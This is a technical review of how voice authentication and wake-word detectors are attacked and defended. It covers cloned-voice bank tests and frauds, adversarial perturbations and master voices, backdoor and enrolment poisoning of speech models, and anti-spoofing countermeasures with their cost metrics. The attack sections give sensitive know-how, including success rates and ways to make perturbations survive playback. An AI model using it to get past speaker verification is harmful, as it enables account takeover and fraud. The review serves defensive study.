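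In 2024, the BBC's Shari Vahl had her voice cloned from a radio interview and played the clone to two banks, Santander and Halifax, which both accepted it. *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks* reports that the clone worked through studio speakers and later through an ordinary tablet at home. Vahl called from her registered phone, so a thief would have needed to steal it and keep it unlocked. Santander said that it had seen no fraud resulting from voice ID and that it made further checks depending on what the customer asked for. Halifax said voice ID was optional. Both banks considered it more secure than traditional security questions.

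Together with the HSBC test, these reports cover five accounts whose owners cooperated. They show that the services could accept a copied voice, but not how often, partly because journalists are more likely to publish a break-in than a failure. The reporters also had clean recordings and the right personal details, but an attacker can take recordings from published interviews, and data breaches have exposed many people's dates of birth.

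The banks' replies are consistent with the tests, since Voice ID may well stop more fraud than security questions do and still accept a good clone. The further checks also matter, since none of the bank tests involved moving money out of an account. But a criminal can use a list of recent transactions even without making a transfer. Vahl describes a woman who believed a caller was from her bank because he knew about her transactions.

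### Who or what the clone deceives

In February 2026 Paolo Molesini, then chairman of the Italian private bank Fideuram, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Carlo Messina, chief executive of Fideuram's parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo. The message asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction. A caller who sounded like a senior partner at a well-known law firm then confirmed the request. According to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), the fraudsters had cloned the lawyer's voice. Molesini told his finance department to arrange transfers, mainly to accounts in China and Hong Kong.

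The fraudsters took €95 million. Authorities in China, Portugal and Italy helped recover about €53 million, and about €36 million was still missing in September. These approximate figures come from two unnamed sources and leave about €6 million unexplained. Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment.

The clone deceived a person and did not have to pass a speaker verifier. The phone call seemed to confirm the message independently, but the fraudsters controlled both. Calling the lawyer back on a number the bank already had could have exposed the fraud, however good the clone was.

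Kamel and colleagues cite three frauds as evidence that weaknesses in voice authentication are no longer theoretical. Fraudsters took €220,000 from a British energy company in 2019, about $35 million from a bank in the United Arab Emirates in 2020 and $25 million from the engineering firm Arup in 2024. But Kamel and colleagues do not identify a speaker verifier in any of these cases. At Arup, an employee made the transfer after a video call with fake versions of several executives. The frauds show that cloned voices can persuade people to send money, which is a different problem from getting past a bank's voice check.

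Friends Against Scams' *New AI voice cloning scam to look out for* reports that British criminals have also used fake "lifestyle surveys" by phone to collect personal details, then cloned the victims' voices to fake their consent to direct debits. This scam doesn't depend on fooling a speaker verifier either, only on a business treating a voice saying "yes" as consent.

Documented cases of criminals using a clone against a speaker verifier are much harder to find. The journalists' tests prove that it can work, but Lloyds in 2023 and Santander in 2024 said they had seen no such fraud. Their statements are some evidence that it was rare at the time, though not that it never happened. A clone that the system accepts looks like an ordinary call from the customer, so the bank may not know how a thief got in. Banks also have little reason to publicise such cases. But the fraud may be rare because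 criminals find it easier to persuade a customer or an employee than to prepare a clone for one account and collect the other details needed to access it.

### Can people recognise a clone?

People cannot reliably detect cloned voices. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time, and identified an AI-generated voice as artificial only about 60% of the time.

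People seem better at detecting a cloned voice when they know the speaker. In a survey of 200 people by Wenger and colleagues, participants told clones from real speech about half the time when the voice was unfamiliar and nearly 80% of the time when they knew it. The clones were made in 2021 and were easier to spot than more recent ones. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* also cautions that people may recognise a clone of a partner or close friend more easily than experiments with strangers' voices suggest.

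Surveys may overstate how well people detect cloned voices, because the question itself warns them that a voice could be fake. Wenger and colleagues also inserted synthetic speech into interviews with 14 participants who trusted the setting, and it deceived a large majority of them. Brief training does not appear to solve the problem. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, training changed listeners' brain responses to cloned speech but did not make their judgements more accurate. A bank therefore gains little by asking its agents to listen for clones, especially since agents usually do not know the customer's voice and have other things to do during the call.

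### What automated callers change

Joe Simmons had to make each of his eight attempts himself. Software that can place a call, answer questions and speak in a cloned voice could keep trying for as long as a bank allowed. McConvey (2026), in *The agentic caller always rings at scale*, reports that AI callers can mimic legitimate customers, tie up support lines and distort a company's fraud statistics. This is the view of Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, and it does not show how often such callers attack speaker verifiers.

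Fraudsters already use automated calls against people on a huge scale. Friends Against Scams describes a British loft-insulation scam that played pre-recorded scripts in British accents to imitate live callers. Investigators traced 300 million of its calls since February 2025 to one telephone company.

An automated caller could get around a limit on attempts per account by moving on to other accounts, and the Azure results from 2021 suggest that this would also improve its chance of success. Wenger and colleagues made ten cloned phrases for each of 40 native English speakers, and Azure accepted about a quarter of the phrases. If every phrase had had the same independent chance, Azure would have accepted at least one for about 95% of the speakers. The actual figure was 62.5%, because some speakers' clones succeeded repeatedly and others' never did. A clone that has already failed several times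 is therefore less likely to succeed on its next attempt than another speaker's clone is on its first.

Cloning also greatly reduces the number of accounts an attacker has to try. If a system falsely accepts one caller in 10,000, an attacker using an ordinary voice would have to try 10,000 accounts on average to get into one. With cloned voices, the average would fall to 2.3, even at the lowest acceptance rate that Hong and colleagues measured, 43.1%. Sending the clones over a phone line would raise that number, as would other security checks, and the attacker needs a recording of each account's owner. But an automated caller can collect recordings by phoning people with a survey.

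A bank can respond by counting failed voice checks across all accounts as well as on each one. Blocking the phone number behind the failures would help only for a while, since callers can change numbers easily. In July 2025, the British investigators found 78 new nuisance numbers from a single internet phone provider. A sudden rise in failures across the whole service would be harder to hide, but it would be a weak signal of good clones, because most attempts using them might succeed.

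## Crafted perturbations and poisoned training data

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to change a classifier's decision. To fool a speaker verifier, an attacker can add a faint sound to their own voice, calculated to raise the verifier's score. Unlike a cloned voice, which resembles the customer's, the recording still sounds like the attacker to a person. The same method can make a keyword spotter classify "no" as "yes" or stop a device from recognising its wake word.

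### Why a faint sound can change the decision

Let x be a recording and δ the perturbation, a list of numbers to add to the samples of x. An attacker who wants to pass as the account holder needs

s(x + δ) > τ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every sample i

where s is the score, τ the threshold and ε the largest change allowed to any sample. To lock the account holder out, the attacker would perturb the account holder's own speech until its score fell below τ. Against a keyword spotter, the aim is to make a wrong label more probable than the right one.

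Attackers usually solve this as an optimisation problem. They look for the δ that minimises

L(x + δ) + λ·‖δ‖

L measures how far the attack is from succeeding. For a speaker verifier it can be τ − s(x + δ). The second term is the size of the perturbation, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to keeping it quiet.

With the network's parameters, an attacker can calculate the gradient, which gives the effect of each sample on the score. If gᵢ is the gradient for sample i, then for small changes

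s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The score rises most when every sample changes by the full ε in the direction of its gradient. Suppose a one-second recording has 16,000 samples on a scale from −1 to 1, ε is 0.002 and every gradient is 0.01 in size. The contributions add up to 0.002 × 0.01 × 16,000 = 0.32, which could lift a stranger's score from 0.20 to 0.52. Changes of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.0025. A verifier that copes well with ordinary noise can therefore still fail against a crafted perturbation that is no louder.

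Real networks are not this simple, so most attacks take several small steps and recalculate the gradient after each. In *AS2T*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) attacked an ECAPA-TDNN verifier with an equal error rate of 0.97%. After a single step of 0.002, the verifier accepted 56.9% of the strangers' recordings as the target speaker. It accepted 99.1% after two steps of 0.0004 and all of them after three.

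### When the attacker sees only scores or decisions

FakeBob, an attack published in 2021, needs only the verifier's scores. It makes many slightly different copies of a recording, obtains a score for each and uses the differences to estimate the gradient. It also estimates the verifier's acceptance threshold. In tests by Bai and colleagues, it fooled an undefended ECAPA-TDNN verifier in 76.6% of attempts, with speech about 300 times as powerful as the perturbation. Everyday noise at that level had only a small effect in the *SVeritas* benchmark.

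Chen and colleagues allowed FakeBob more attempts and got success rates of 98% to 100% in speaker identification. But the perturbations had roughly 20 to 90 times as much power as those calculated with full access to the network. Each attack could also use up to 100,000 scores, from 1,000 rounds of 100 altered copies. A caller to a bank sees no scores and gets only a few attempts, so FakeBob is impractical there. A company that offers speaker verification through a programming interface is more exposed. It can protect itself by returning only decisions and limiting how many requests each client makes.

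Hiding the scores does not prevent every attack. An attacker who sees only the system's decisions can start from a sound it accepts and gradually change it towards the sound they want, undoing any change that causes a rejection. This also takes many attempts. Against a speaker verifier, the attacker would normally start from a recording of the victim, which they could instead replay or use to clone the victim's voice.

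### Practising on a different model

An attacker can avoid querying the target by preparing the perturbation on a substitute network and hoping that it transfers. Chen and colleagues tested this on every pair of 14 speaker recognition models, trying to make each model mistake one enrolled person for another of their choosing. Perturbations prepared on one model raised the success rate on another by at most 17.8 percentage points, and usually by less than five. Transfer worked better between models with similar designs, but not always equally well in both directions. When any wrong name counted as a success, perturbations prepared on a network called SincNet reduced another network's accuracy by 36.6 points, while those prepared on that network reduced SincNet's by only 4.3.

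*Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher success rates against four speaker verifiers. Perturbations prepared on one network fooled another in 11% to 78% of cases, depending on the pair. Preparing them on three networks at once and testing them on the fourth raised the range to 67% to 89%. These rates are higher than the 2022 results partly because Wang and colleagues allowed changes five times as large. Their task was also easier, since a recording only has to score above a threshold to fool a verifier, while to fool an identification system it has to score higher for the chosen person than for anyone else on the list.

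A perturbation can also affect a classifier it was not designed for. In *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025) perturbed recordings so that a speech recogniser would transcribe them as chosen phrases, then checked whether two speaker verifiers still recognised the speakers. When the phrase was "open the door", both verifiers recognised all 109 people at a threshold that admits one stranger in 1,000. One of them recognised only 44% when the phrase was a long sentence. Longer phrases tended to need louder perturbations, which may explain most of the drop. Short commands are evidently the greater danger for an assistant that checks the voice as well as the words. The experiment assumed full access to the speech recogniser and used audio files directly, without playing them through a loudspeaker.

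### What rooms, loudspeakers and phone lines do to a perturbation

A perturbation depends on thousands of tiny changes that all push the score the same way. A room adds background noise, and its echoes mix each sample with earlier ones. A loudspeaker and a microphone amplify some frequencies more than others. These distortions can disrupt the pattern of changes while leaving the speech clear.

Chen and colleagues simulated these effects using echoes measured in real rooms, and counted any wrong name as a success. Perturbations calculated without regard to the room still worked 80.0% of the time with the echoes alone. With white noise at a tenth of the speech's power instead, the success rate was 7.5%, compared with 85.4% for music at the same level and 90.9% for other people's speech. White noise was more disruptive probably because it spreads over all frequencies and so disturbs more of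 the pattern.

The attacker can prepare for this by applying many random echoes and noises during the calculation and keeping only changes that help on average. With this preparation, the success rates in the same tests were 100% with echoes and 99.8% with white noise. An attack that fails in a room may therefore fail only because the attacker didn't design it for room conditions.

Wang and colleagues played their perturbed recordings through three loudspeakers, costing about $50 to $300, into three phones. They also trained a network to imitate playback and used it to make perturbations more likely to survive it. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. For the playback tests, this is the average over all nine pairs of loudspeaker and phone.

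| Prepared on | Target | As a file | Played aloud | Played aloud, prepared for playback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | ECAPA-TDNN | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| RawNet3 | RawNet3 | 100% | 33.5% | 66.9% |
| Three other networks | ECAPA-TDNN | 70.3% | 57.8% | 75.8% |
| Three other networks | RawNet3 | 88.9% | 79.5% | 80.8% |

RawNet3 works directly on the waveform, while the other three networks start from features based on the mel scale. Perturbations designed for RawNet3 can therefore rely on fine details of the waveform that playback destroys. Perturbations prepared on the other three networks, without access to RawNet3, survived playback much better, so full knowledge of the target is not always an advantage when the attack is played through a loudspeaker.

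These rates are probably higher than an attacker would achieve in an ordinary room, because the loudspeaker stood 30 centimetres from the phone in a soundproof studio. The attacks also used the same enrolment recording as the verifier, whereas a real attacker would usually have only a different recording of the victim. However, the calculation stopped as soon as the score passed the threshold, which made the test harder for the attacker by leaving little margin for losses during playback.

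Phone lines should weaken perturbations further. A traditional landline removes frequencies above about 3,400 hertz, and mobile codecs discard details that people barely hear, which a quiet perturbation depends on. Bai and colleagues passed attacked recordings through three codecs based on neural networks, which reduced the verifier's equal error rate from 69.4% to between 8.7% and 18.9%. Phone networks use different codecs, however, and an attacker who knows the codec could account for it when calculating the perturbation, just as they can account for a room's acoustics. Wang and colleagues used phones only to record, not to place calls, so their success rates cannot be applied directly to a bank's phone service.

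### Music that stops an Echo from hearing its name

*Adversarial Music* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2019) is the clearest demonstration of an attack on a commercial keyword spotter. The researchers wanted to stop an Amazon Echo from responding to "Alexa". They had no access to its detector, so they built their own version from Amazon's published descriptions and trained it on public speech collections and their own recordings of the word.

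The perturbation was a sequence of synthetic guitar notes. The researchers simulated the echoes of different rooms while adjusting the pitch and volume of each note to make their detector miss the wake word. Music can seem harmless even when it is loud, so this perturbation could be much louder than the ones above. Its volume ranged from 40 decibels to 70, about as loud as the people saying "Alexa".

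The real Echo detected 92% of the wake words without the music and 10% with it. The study also reports that precision, the share of detections that were correct, fell from 93% to 11%. That would mean many false activations, but the study describes them as relatively uncommon, so the drop in detected wake words is the more reliable result.

With the crafted notes playing at 70 decibels from 2.3 metres away, the Echo responded to the wake word in 14 of 90 attempts. It responded in 264 of 270 when random notes, random tunes or popular guitar pieces were played at the same volume and distance. The crafted notes were less effective when they were quieter or further away. They also had to overlap the wake word, and the Echo responded every time if they started a second after it. Playing them in a loop removed the need to time them. Notes calculated without the room simulation did not work.

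The tests at different distances and volumes involved only two people, and Amazon has had years since then to change its detectors. But the experiment showed that a perturbation can transfer from a home-made detector to a commercial one and still work when played in a real room. The harm is limited because the music can only stop the device from responding, which would matter most to someone who depends on voice control, for instance to call for help.

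### One perturbation for any sentence

The speaker attacks described so far need a separate calculation for every recording. A bank could defeat them by asking callers to read out random words, because the attacker cannot prepare a recording in advance. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Attack on Practical Speaker Verification System Using Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, got around this with a perturbation that works whatever the attacker says. They calculated it by searching for a single δ that raised the score on each of 15 recordings of the attacker saying different things. The attacker then reads the requested words aloud while a laptop plays the perturbation.

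In a meeting room with three volunteers, the attack succeeded every time one man impersonated the other, using sentences that had not been used to calculate the perturbation. Gaussian noise with the same maximum amplitude never worked. The perturbation raised the speech recogniser's word error rate only from 11.4% to 15.0%, so it hardly affected the check on the words. Because the attacker was speaking live, a replay detector passed 67.7% of the attempts, compared with 37.7% for earlier attacks that played everything through a loudspeaker.

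The attackers had full knowledge of the verifier and measured the room's echoes beforehand. They needed a recording of the victim and a separate perturbation for each pair of attacker and victim. Live voice conversion would usually be a simpler way to get into a bank account, since it needs no access to the bank's verification model. A perturbation is more useful when a person is also listening and expects to hear the attacker's own voice.

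### One voice for many accounts

A master voice is a sound that matches many enrolled people at once. The attacker adjusts a speech sample to raise its average match score against a large group of speakers. This group stands in for the enrolled people, so the attacker doesn't need their recordings. In *Dictionary Attacks on Speaker Verification* (2022), Marras, Korus and colleagues report that such sounds matched on average 69% of the women and 38% of the men, at a threshold that accepted 1% of ordinary strangers.

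The false accept rate does not reveal this weakness because it is an average over natural voices, which do not include master voices. Limiting attempts on each account gives little protection, since the attacker can try one sound once on every account. Score normalisation should help, because a sound that matches everybody also scores highly against the cohort. In the earlier example, normalisation turned a clear call's raw score of 0.55 into 3.5. For a master voice with a cohort average of 0.50, the same raw score would become only 1.75. An attacker who knew about the normalisation could try to score highly against customers but not the cohort, which is much harder if the bank keeps the cohort secret.

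### Training small keyword models to resist

A developer can make a classifier more resistant by attacking it throughout training. For each recording, adversarial training first looks for the perturbation that causes the largest loss and then adjusts the network's parameters w to reduce that loss:

minimise over w the average of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y; w) ]

where y is the correct label. This costs some ordinary accuracy, because the network has to give up features that help with clean speech but are easy to manipulate. It is especially hard for the small networks in always-on devices, which have little capacity to spare.

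*VIC-KD* (Guimarães, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) tested a keyword spotter with 80,400 parameters on the 12-class version of Speech Commands. After ordinary training, it classified 96.4% of clean clips correctly but only 3.1% of attacked ones, less than the 8% or so expected from guessing. Adversarial training raised accuracy on attacked clips to 80.3% and lowered it on clean clips to 94.7%.

Their own method, VIC-KD, adds distillation, in which a small "student" network learns from a large "teacher". The teacher processes one version of a clip, for example with noise or echoes, and the student processes another version with a perturbation added. The student learns to produce nearly the same internal representation as the teacher. Two further loss terms keep the student from giving every clip the same representation or encoding the same information several times. The student correctly classified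 96.4% of clean clips and 86.3% of attacked ones. The method doesn't slow the student down on the device, but training took four times as long as with a competing distillation method.

Distillation alone does not provide this protection. When the small network learned from a resistant teacher in the usual way, it classified only 6.8% of attacked clips correctly.

The attacker in these tests had full access to the trained network, which makes them a fair test of adversarial training because the defence consists entirely of the network's parameters. But the attacks never changed a sample by more than 0.0015, the limit used in training. Music as loud as the speaker far exceeds that limit, so these results do not show that VIC-KD would have protected the Echo. The effect on ordinary accuracy is also uncertain for a wake word, because accuracy on short clips could stay at 96.4% while the number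 of false activations per day changed greatly. A good result against known attacks is also weaker evidence than a robustness certificate, which proves that no change up to a stated size alters the decision on a given input.

### Cleaning the input

Instead of retraining the classifier, a developer can purify every recording, which means processing it before it reaches the network. White noise, which disrupted the perturbations in the simulated rooms, can also serve as a defence. Bai and colleagues examined a purifier called AudioPure, which adds noise and then removes it with a second network. The noise provided nearly all of the protection. The equal error rate under attack was 3.85% with both steps and 4.05% with the noise alone.

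But noise also makes genuine speech harder to verify, so Bai and colleagues trained a network, PnP, to choose noise that disrupts perturbations but preserves the speaker's characteristics. The table gives equal error rates for an ECAPA-TDNN verifier. "Unaware" attackers targeted only the verifier, while "aware" attackers also had full access to the purifier.

| Defence | No attack | Unaware attacker | Aware attacker |
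|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 69.35% | – |
| Random noise | 2.95% | 3.80% | 41.60% |
| AudioPure | 2.90% | 3.85% | 10.40% |
| PnP, one step | 1.75% | 4.45% | 11.15% |
| PnP, two steps | 2.40% | 4.10% | 9.35% |

The rate of 69.35% is worse than guessing, which means impostors using perturbations typically scored higher than genuine speakers. All four defences seem excellent against an attacker who doesn't know about them, but random noise loses most of its value against one who does, because the attacker can allow for it when calculating the perturbation, much as they would for a noisy room. PnP remains more effective, but even the two-step version has an error rate about four times as high as without an attack. An attacker who averaged each step over many samples of the noise might do better still.

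One-step PnP reduced FakeBob's success rate from 76.6% to 3.4%. It takes about 14 milliseconds per second of speech on a data-centre graphics processor, so it would be fast enough for a bank.

The loss of ordinary accuracy could be a problem. If the scores follow normal curves, as in the earlier calculation for a strict threshold, an increase in the equal error rate from 1.25% to 1.75% raises the share of genuine calls that the bank rejects at one false accept in 10,000 from about 22% to 31%. That increase is hard to justify if few attackers use perturbations, and there is little evidence that many do.

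Purification is also unlikely to recover the original recording for an investigator who needs it as evidence. *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that only a remover trained together with the network that produced a perturbation could nearly eliminate it. A remover trained on examples from a known attack hardly reduced perturbations calculated step by step.

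### Detecting perturbed speech

A bank could leave genuine calls untouched and try to reject perturbed ones. One method compares the verifier's score before and after purification, since removing a perturbation usually changes the score much more than cleaning ordinary speech does. With PnP, this method detected 96.6% of attacked recordings and wrongly flagged 1% of genuine ones.

Those attacks targeted the same verifier that the detector used. If the attacker prepared the perturbation on a different network, the score may change less. Wang and colleagues tested an earlier detector of this type on attacks that included many such transferred ones. It missed 30.0% of attacked recordings and wrongly flagged 12.1% of genuine ones.

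Wang and colleagues' own detector learns what genuine speech is like and flags anything too different. Its training data contains no attacks, so it cannot become too specialised in known ones. Its equal error rate was 11.2%. At the chosen threshold, it wrongly flagged 2.6% of recordings from audiobooks but 19.9% of those from online videos, even though it was trained on speech from both.

Even a detector with the better figure would be hard to use if attacks were rare. If 100 of every 100,000 calls contained a perturbation, it would catch about 89 of them and flag about 2,600 genuine calls, so only one alarm in 30 would be real. Neither study tested its detector against an attacker who was trying to avoid detection as well as fool the verifier. Attackers who knew about purification did much better against it, so the detection rates are best treated as upper limits.

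### Triggers hidden in the training data

An attacker who can alter the training data can create a weakness instead of having to find one. In a backdoor attack, they add a particular sound, the trigger, to some of the training recordings and give all of these the same label. The network learns to associate the trigger with that label. It behaves normally until somebody plays the trigger, so ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal the backdoor.

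In *Can You Hear It?* (2021), Koffas and colleagues poisoned training data from Speech Commands with ultrasonic triggers, which people cannot hear. Altering less than 1% of the training data was enough for the trigger to work every time. In a collection the size of Speech Commands, 1% is about 1,060 recordings, roughly what 26 of its volunteers contributed. A simple defence is to filter out everything above 8,000 hertz before training and use, which removes the ultrasonic trigger. An audible trigger, such as a short tone or a cough, would survive the filter.

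Speaker verification is harder to attack in this way because the bank's customers are usually not in the training data, so the attacker has no label for the person they want to impersonate. Zhai and colleagues got around this in *Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification* (2021) by dividing the training speakers into groups with similar voices and using a different trigger for each group, so that the network placed each trigger close to one kind of voice. The attacker then plays the triggers in turn until one is close enough to the customer's voice. This requires no recording of the customer, but it needs several attempts, so locking the account after a few failures would help.

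Attackers can also target enrolment data. Suppose two recordings of the same person score 0.70 against each other, two strangers score 0, and the system averages the enrolment recordings. If the reference is made from two recordings of the customer, the customer's next call scores 0.76. If an attacker adds two of their own recordings, both the customer and the attacker score 0.54. Both would pass at 0.42, the threshold of the ECAPA-TDNN verifier in the AS2T tests, and the customer might never notice. A bank can prevent this by comparing the enrolment recordings with each other, since the attacker's would score 0 against the customer's. It can also require proof of identity other than the voice before changing the reference.

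There is no comparably simple way to check a large training collection. Developers can look for repeated sounds or suspicious labels, or use only data whose origin they know. The second option reduces accuracy somewhat. The best network on VoxCeleb was less accurate without its extra training data, and even then it depended on millions of hours of unlabelled speech, far more than anyone could listen to.

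## Detecting fake speech and combining the check with speaker verification

A countermeasure detects spoofed speech by its artefacts, the small traces that a spoofing method leaves in the sound. Some are in the spectrum, such as too little energy in a frequency band, and others are in the timing, such as an unnatural transition between two sounds. Jung, Heo and colleagues (2021), in *AASIST*, point out that the artefacts depend on the type of attack and the particular algorithm. A countermeasure trained on one speech synthesiser may therefore miss speech from another.

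Human listeners are not a good substitute for automated detection. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) tested 1,768 people on speech from 138 synthesis and conversion systems. The listeners recognised 71.2% of the fakes, about the same as in an earlier study, but only 64.1% of the genuine recordings, compared with 72.7% in the earlier study. People have apparently become more suspicious without getting better at spotting fakes.

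### Raw waveforms and pretrained speech networks

AASIST, a countermeasure designed by Jung and colleagues, takes about four seconds of raw waveform as input. Seventy filters and several convolutional layers turn the samples into a table of features by frequency and time. The network then builds two graphs, one with a node for each frequency band and one with a node for each moment. It gives every pair of nodes a weight, so it can learn which bands or moments to compare. It also discards the least useful nodes.

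Next, AASIST joins the two graphs so it can detect artefacts in a particular band at a particular moment. Two parallel branches process the joined graph, and the network keeps the larger of their values at each position, so each branch can specialise in different artefacts. The final layer produces one score for "genuine" and one for "spoofed".

AASIST, a fake-speech detector, has only 297,000 parameters. On ASVspoof 2019, a public test with 13 spoofing methods, its equal error rate averaged 1.13% over three training runs and was 0.83% in the best one. A version with 85,000 parameters reached 0.99%. It takes up 332 kilobytes, which is small enough for many of the devices that run keyword spotters.

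These results did not hold for distorted audio. In *Automatic speaker verification spoofing and deepfake detection using wav2vec 2.0*, Tak, Todisco and colleagues (2022) tested AASIST on one set of recordings altered by phone transmission and another altered by audio compression. They then replaced its filters with wav2vec 2.0, a large self-supervised network that had learned from genuine speech in 128 languages, and trained the whole system on spoofed and genuine examples from ASVspoof 2019. The "extras" in the table are an attention layer and training recordings with added noise and distortion.

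| First stage of the countermeasure | Phone transmission | Compressed audio |
|---|---|---|
| AASIST's own filters | 11.47% | 21.06% |
| AASIST's own filters, with extras | 7.65% | 24.42% |
| Pretrained network | 6.15% | 7.69% |
| Pretrained network, with extras | 0.82% | 2.85% |

The figures are equal error rates from the best of three runs. The averages for the last row were 1.00% and 3.69%. When Tak and colleagues replaced AASIST's graphs with a much simpler classifier, the rates rose only to 1.19% and 4.38%, so most of the improvement came from the pretrained network. That network had already learned how much genuine speech varies, which probably made it less likely to misclassify an unfamiliar distortion as a sign of synthesis.

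Pretraining alone was not enough. In one of the seven transmission conditions, the pretrained network without the extras had an error rate of 19.1%, worse than the 15.6% with AASIST's own filters. Adding the extras reduced the error rate to 0.56%. The pretrained network also has about 300 million parameters, roughly 1,000 times as many as AASIST, so it can run on a bank's server but not on a small device. *SpAArSIST* (2026) presents a sparser version of AASIST intended to be more efficient.

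### In series, by merging scores or in one model

A countermeasure cannot replace the speaker verifier, because a stranger's natural speech is also genuine. The simplest way to combine the two is to run them in series and turn the caller away if either rejects the call. Suppose their errors are independent, and the verifier wrongly rejects 5% of a customer's calls and the countermeasure 3%. The bank then rejects 1 − 0.95 × 0.97, or about 7.9%, of the customer's calls. A clone that passes the verifier 60% of the time and the countermeasure 5% of the time gets through in 3% of attempts.

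The bank can see which check rejected a call and replace either one without retraining the other. But each check needs its own threshold, and a caller who narrowly fails one cannot make up for it with a very high score on the other.

Merging the scores gives a single number and a single threshold. A plain average is risky, because a good clone can score so highly on the voice that it outweighs strong evidence of synthesis. Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification*, explain why a non-linear formula works better:

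s = −ln[ (1 − ρ)·e^(−v) + ρ·e^(−c) ]

Here v is the logarithm of how many times more likely the recording is if it comes from the customer than if it comes from a stranger. The countermeasure's score c is the same quantity with a spoof in place of the stranger. The weight ρ is the share of spoofs among the calls the bank should reject.

A cloned voice might score v = 8 and c = −3. The voice is then about 3,000 times more likely to be the customer's than a stranger's, but the recording is 20 times more likely to be a spoof than genuine. The average of the two scores is 2.5, so a system with a threshold of 0 would accept the clone. With ρ = 0.5, the formula gives −2.3 and the system rejects it. The lower score mostly determines the formula's result, so a caller needs good evidence on both questions.

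The third option is to train one network that takes the enrolment recording and the new one and produces a single score. Training can then adjust every part for the decision the bank cares about. But Kurnaz and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether the network accepted a fake because it missed an artefact or because it confused two voices. Joining the embeddings of a verifier and a countermeasure before a final classifier causes much the same problem. The system Kurnaz and colleagues built trains the verifier and countermeasure together but keeps a separate score for each.

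### What the errors cost

An equal error rate is a poor way to compare these designs because it combines two kinds of false accept, strangers and spoofs, and so depends on the proportion of each in the test. Suppose a system accepts 1% of strangers and 21% of spoofs. Its overall false accept rate is 11% if the test has equal numbers of each, but 3% if nine tenths of the impostors are strangers.

A detection cost function avoids this by giving each kind of error an explicit weight. For a countermeasure alone, ASVspoof 5, a 2024 competition, used

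DCF = β·P_miss + P_fa, with β = C_miss·(1 − π) / (C_fa·π)

P_miss is the share of genuine speech that the countermeasure rejects, and P_fa is the share of spoofed speech that it accepts. C_miss and C_fa are the penalties for those errors, and π is the assumed share of spoofed speech. The organisers set π to 5% and made the penalty for accepting a spoof ten times the penalty for rejecting genuine speech. This gives β = 0.95/(10 × 0.05) = 1.9. A percentage point of false rejects counts almost twice as much as a percentage point of false accepts, because genuine speech is assumed to be 19 times as common, which outweighs the tenfold difference in penalties.

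Shim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *a-DCF*, extended the function to three kinds of trial, in which the speech comes from the right person, another person or a spoofing attack:

a-DCF = [ C_miss·π_tar·P_miss + C_non·π_non·P_non + C_spf·π_spf·P_spf ] / D

P_non and P_spf are the shares of strangers and spoofs that the system accepts, and the costs C and assumed frequencies π are defined as before. D is the cost of accepting everyone or rejecting everyone, whichever is lower, so a system with a normalized cost of 1 is no better than one that gives every speaker the same answer.

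ASVspoof 5 assumed 94.05% genuine customers, 0.95% strangers and 5% spoofs, and again made each false accept ten times as costly as a false reject. Accepting everyone would cost 10 × 0.0095 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.595, and rejecting everyone 0.9405, so D is 0.595. The formula becomes

a-DCF ≈ 1.58·P_miss + 0.16·P_non + 0.84·P_spf

A system that rejects 5% of customers and accepts 1% of strangers and 10% of spoofs has a detection cost of 0.079 + 0.0016 + 0.084, or about 0.165. If it accepted 60% of spoofs, as a verifier without a countermeasure might, the detection cost would rise to about 0.58.

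The result depends on how common spoofs are. If they made up 0.1% of calls instead of 5%, each percentage point of false rejects would cost about 99 times as much as each percentage point of accepted spoofs. A bank might then prefer a much more lenient countermeasure.

Shim and colleagues used the function to compare several combined systems on ASVspoof 2019, assuming 1% strangers and 1% spoofs. A speaker verifier followed by AASIST got 0.43 (lower is better) when the verifier's threshold was very low and 0.05 when it was higher. With the low threshold, strangers got past the verifier, and AASIST then accepted them because their speech was genuine. Three competition entries that merged scores or embeddings got 0.006 to 0.022, and four single-model systems got 0.042 to 0.107. Shim and colleagues caution that the experiments were too limited to identify the best approach.

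### ASVspoof 5

*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the competition, which 53 teams entered. Its database has almost 2,000 speakers, who read audiobooks aloud with their own equipment, whereas earlier ASVspoof databases used about 100 speakers in studio conditions. The evaluation used 16 attacks, seven of them adversarial, and none appeared in the training data. One part of the competition tested countermeasures alone, and the other tested systems that combine them with speaker verification.

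The organisers also made the fakes harder to detect than in earlier competitions. Their shorter summary, *ASVspoof 5* (2024), reports that the builders of the cloning systems tuned them against a stand-in speaker verifier and several stand-in countermeasures, including AASIST. This may partly explain why AASIST, one of the official baselines, had an equal error rate of 29.1%.

Teams could enter under restricted conditions, which limited them almost entirely to the competition's data, or under open conditions, which allowed outside data and pretrained speech networks.

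| | Restricted data | Open, with pretrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Best countermeasure, cost | 0.24 | 0.075 |
| Best countermeasure, equal error rate | 8.6% | 2.6% |
| Best combined system, cost | 0.28 | 0.07 |

The organisers' speaker verifier got 0.69 without a countermeasure (lower is better). Adding AASIST, which was a weak countermeasure here, and merging the scores reduced this only to 0.68. A single-model baseline did better, at 0.57, but the leading teams all used a verifier with separate countermeasures.

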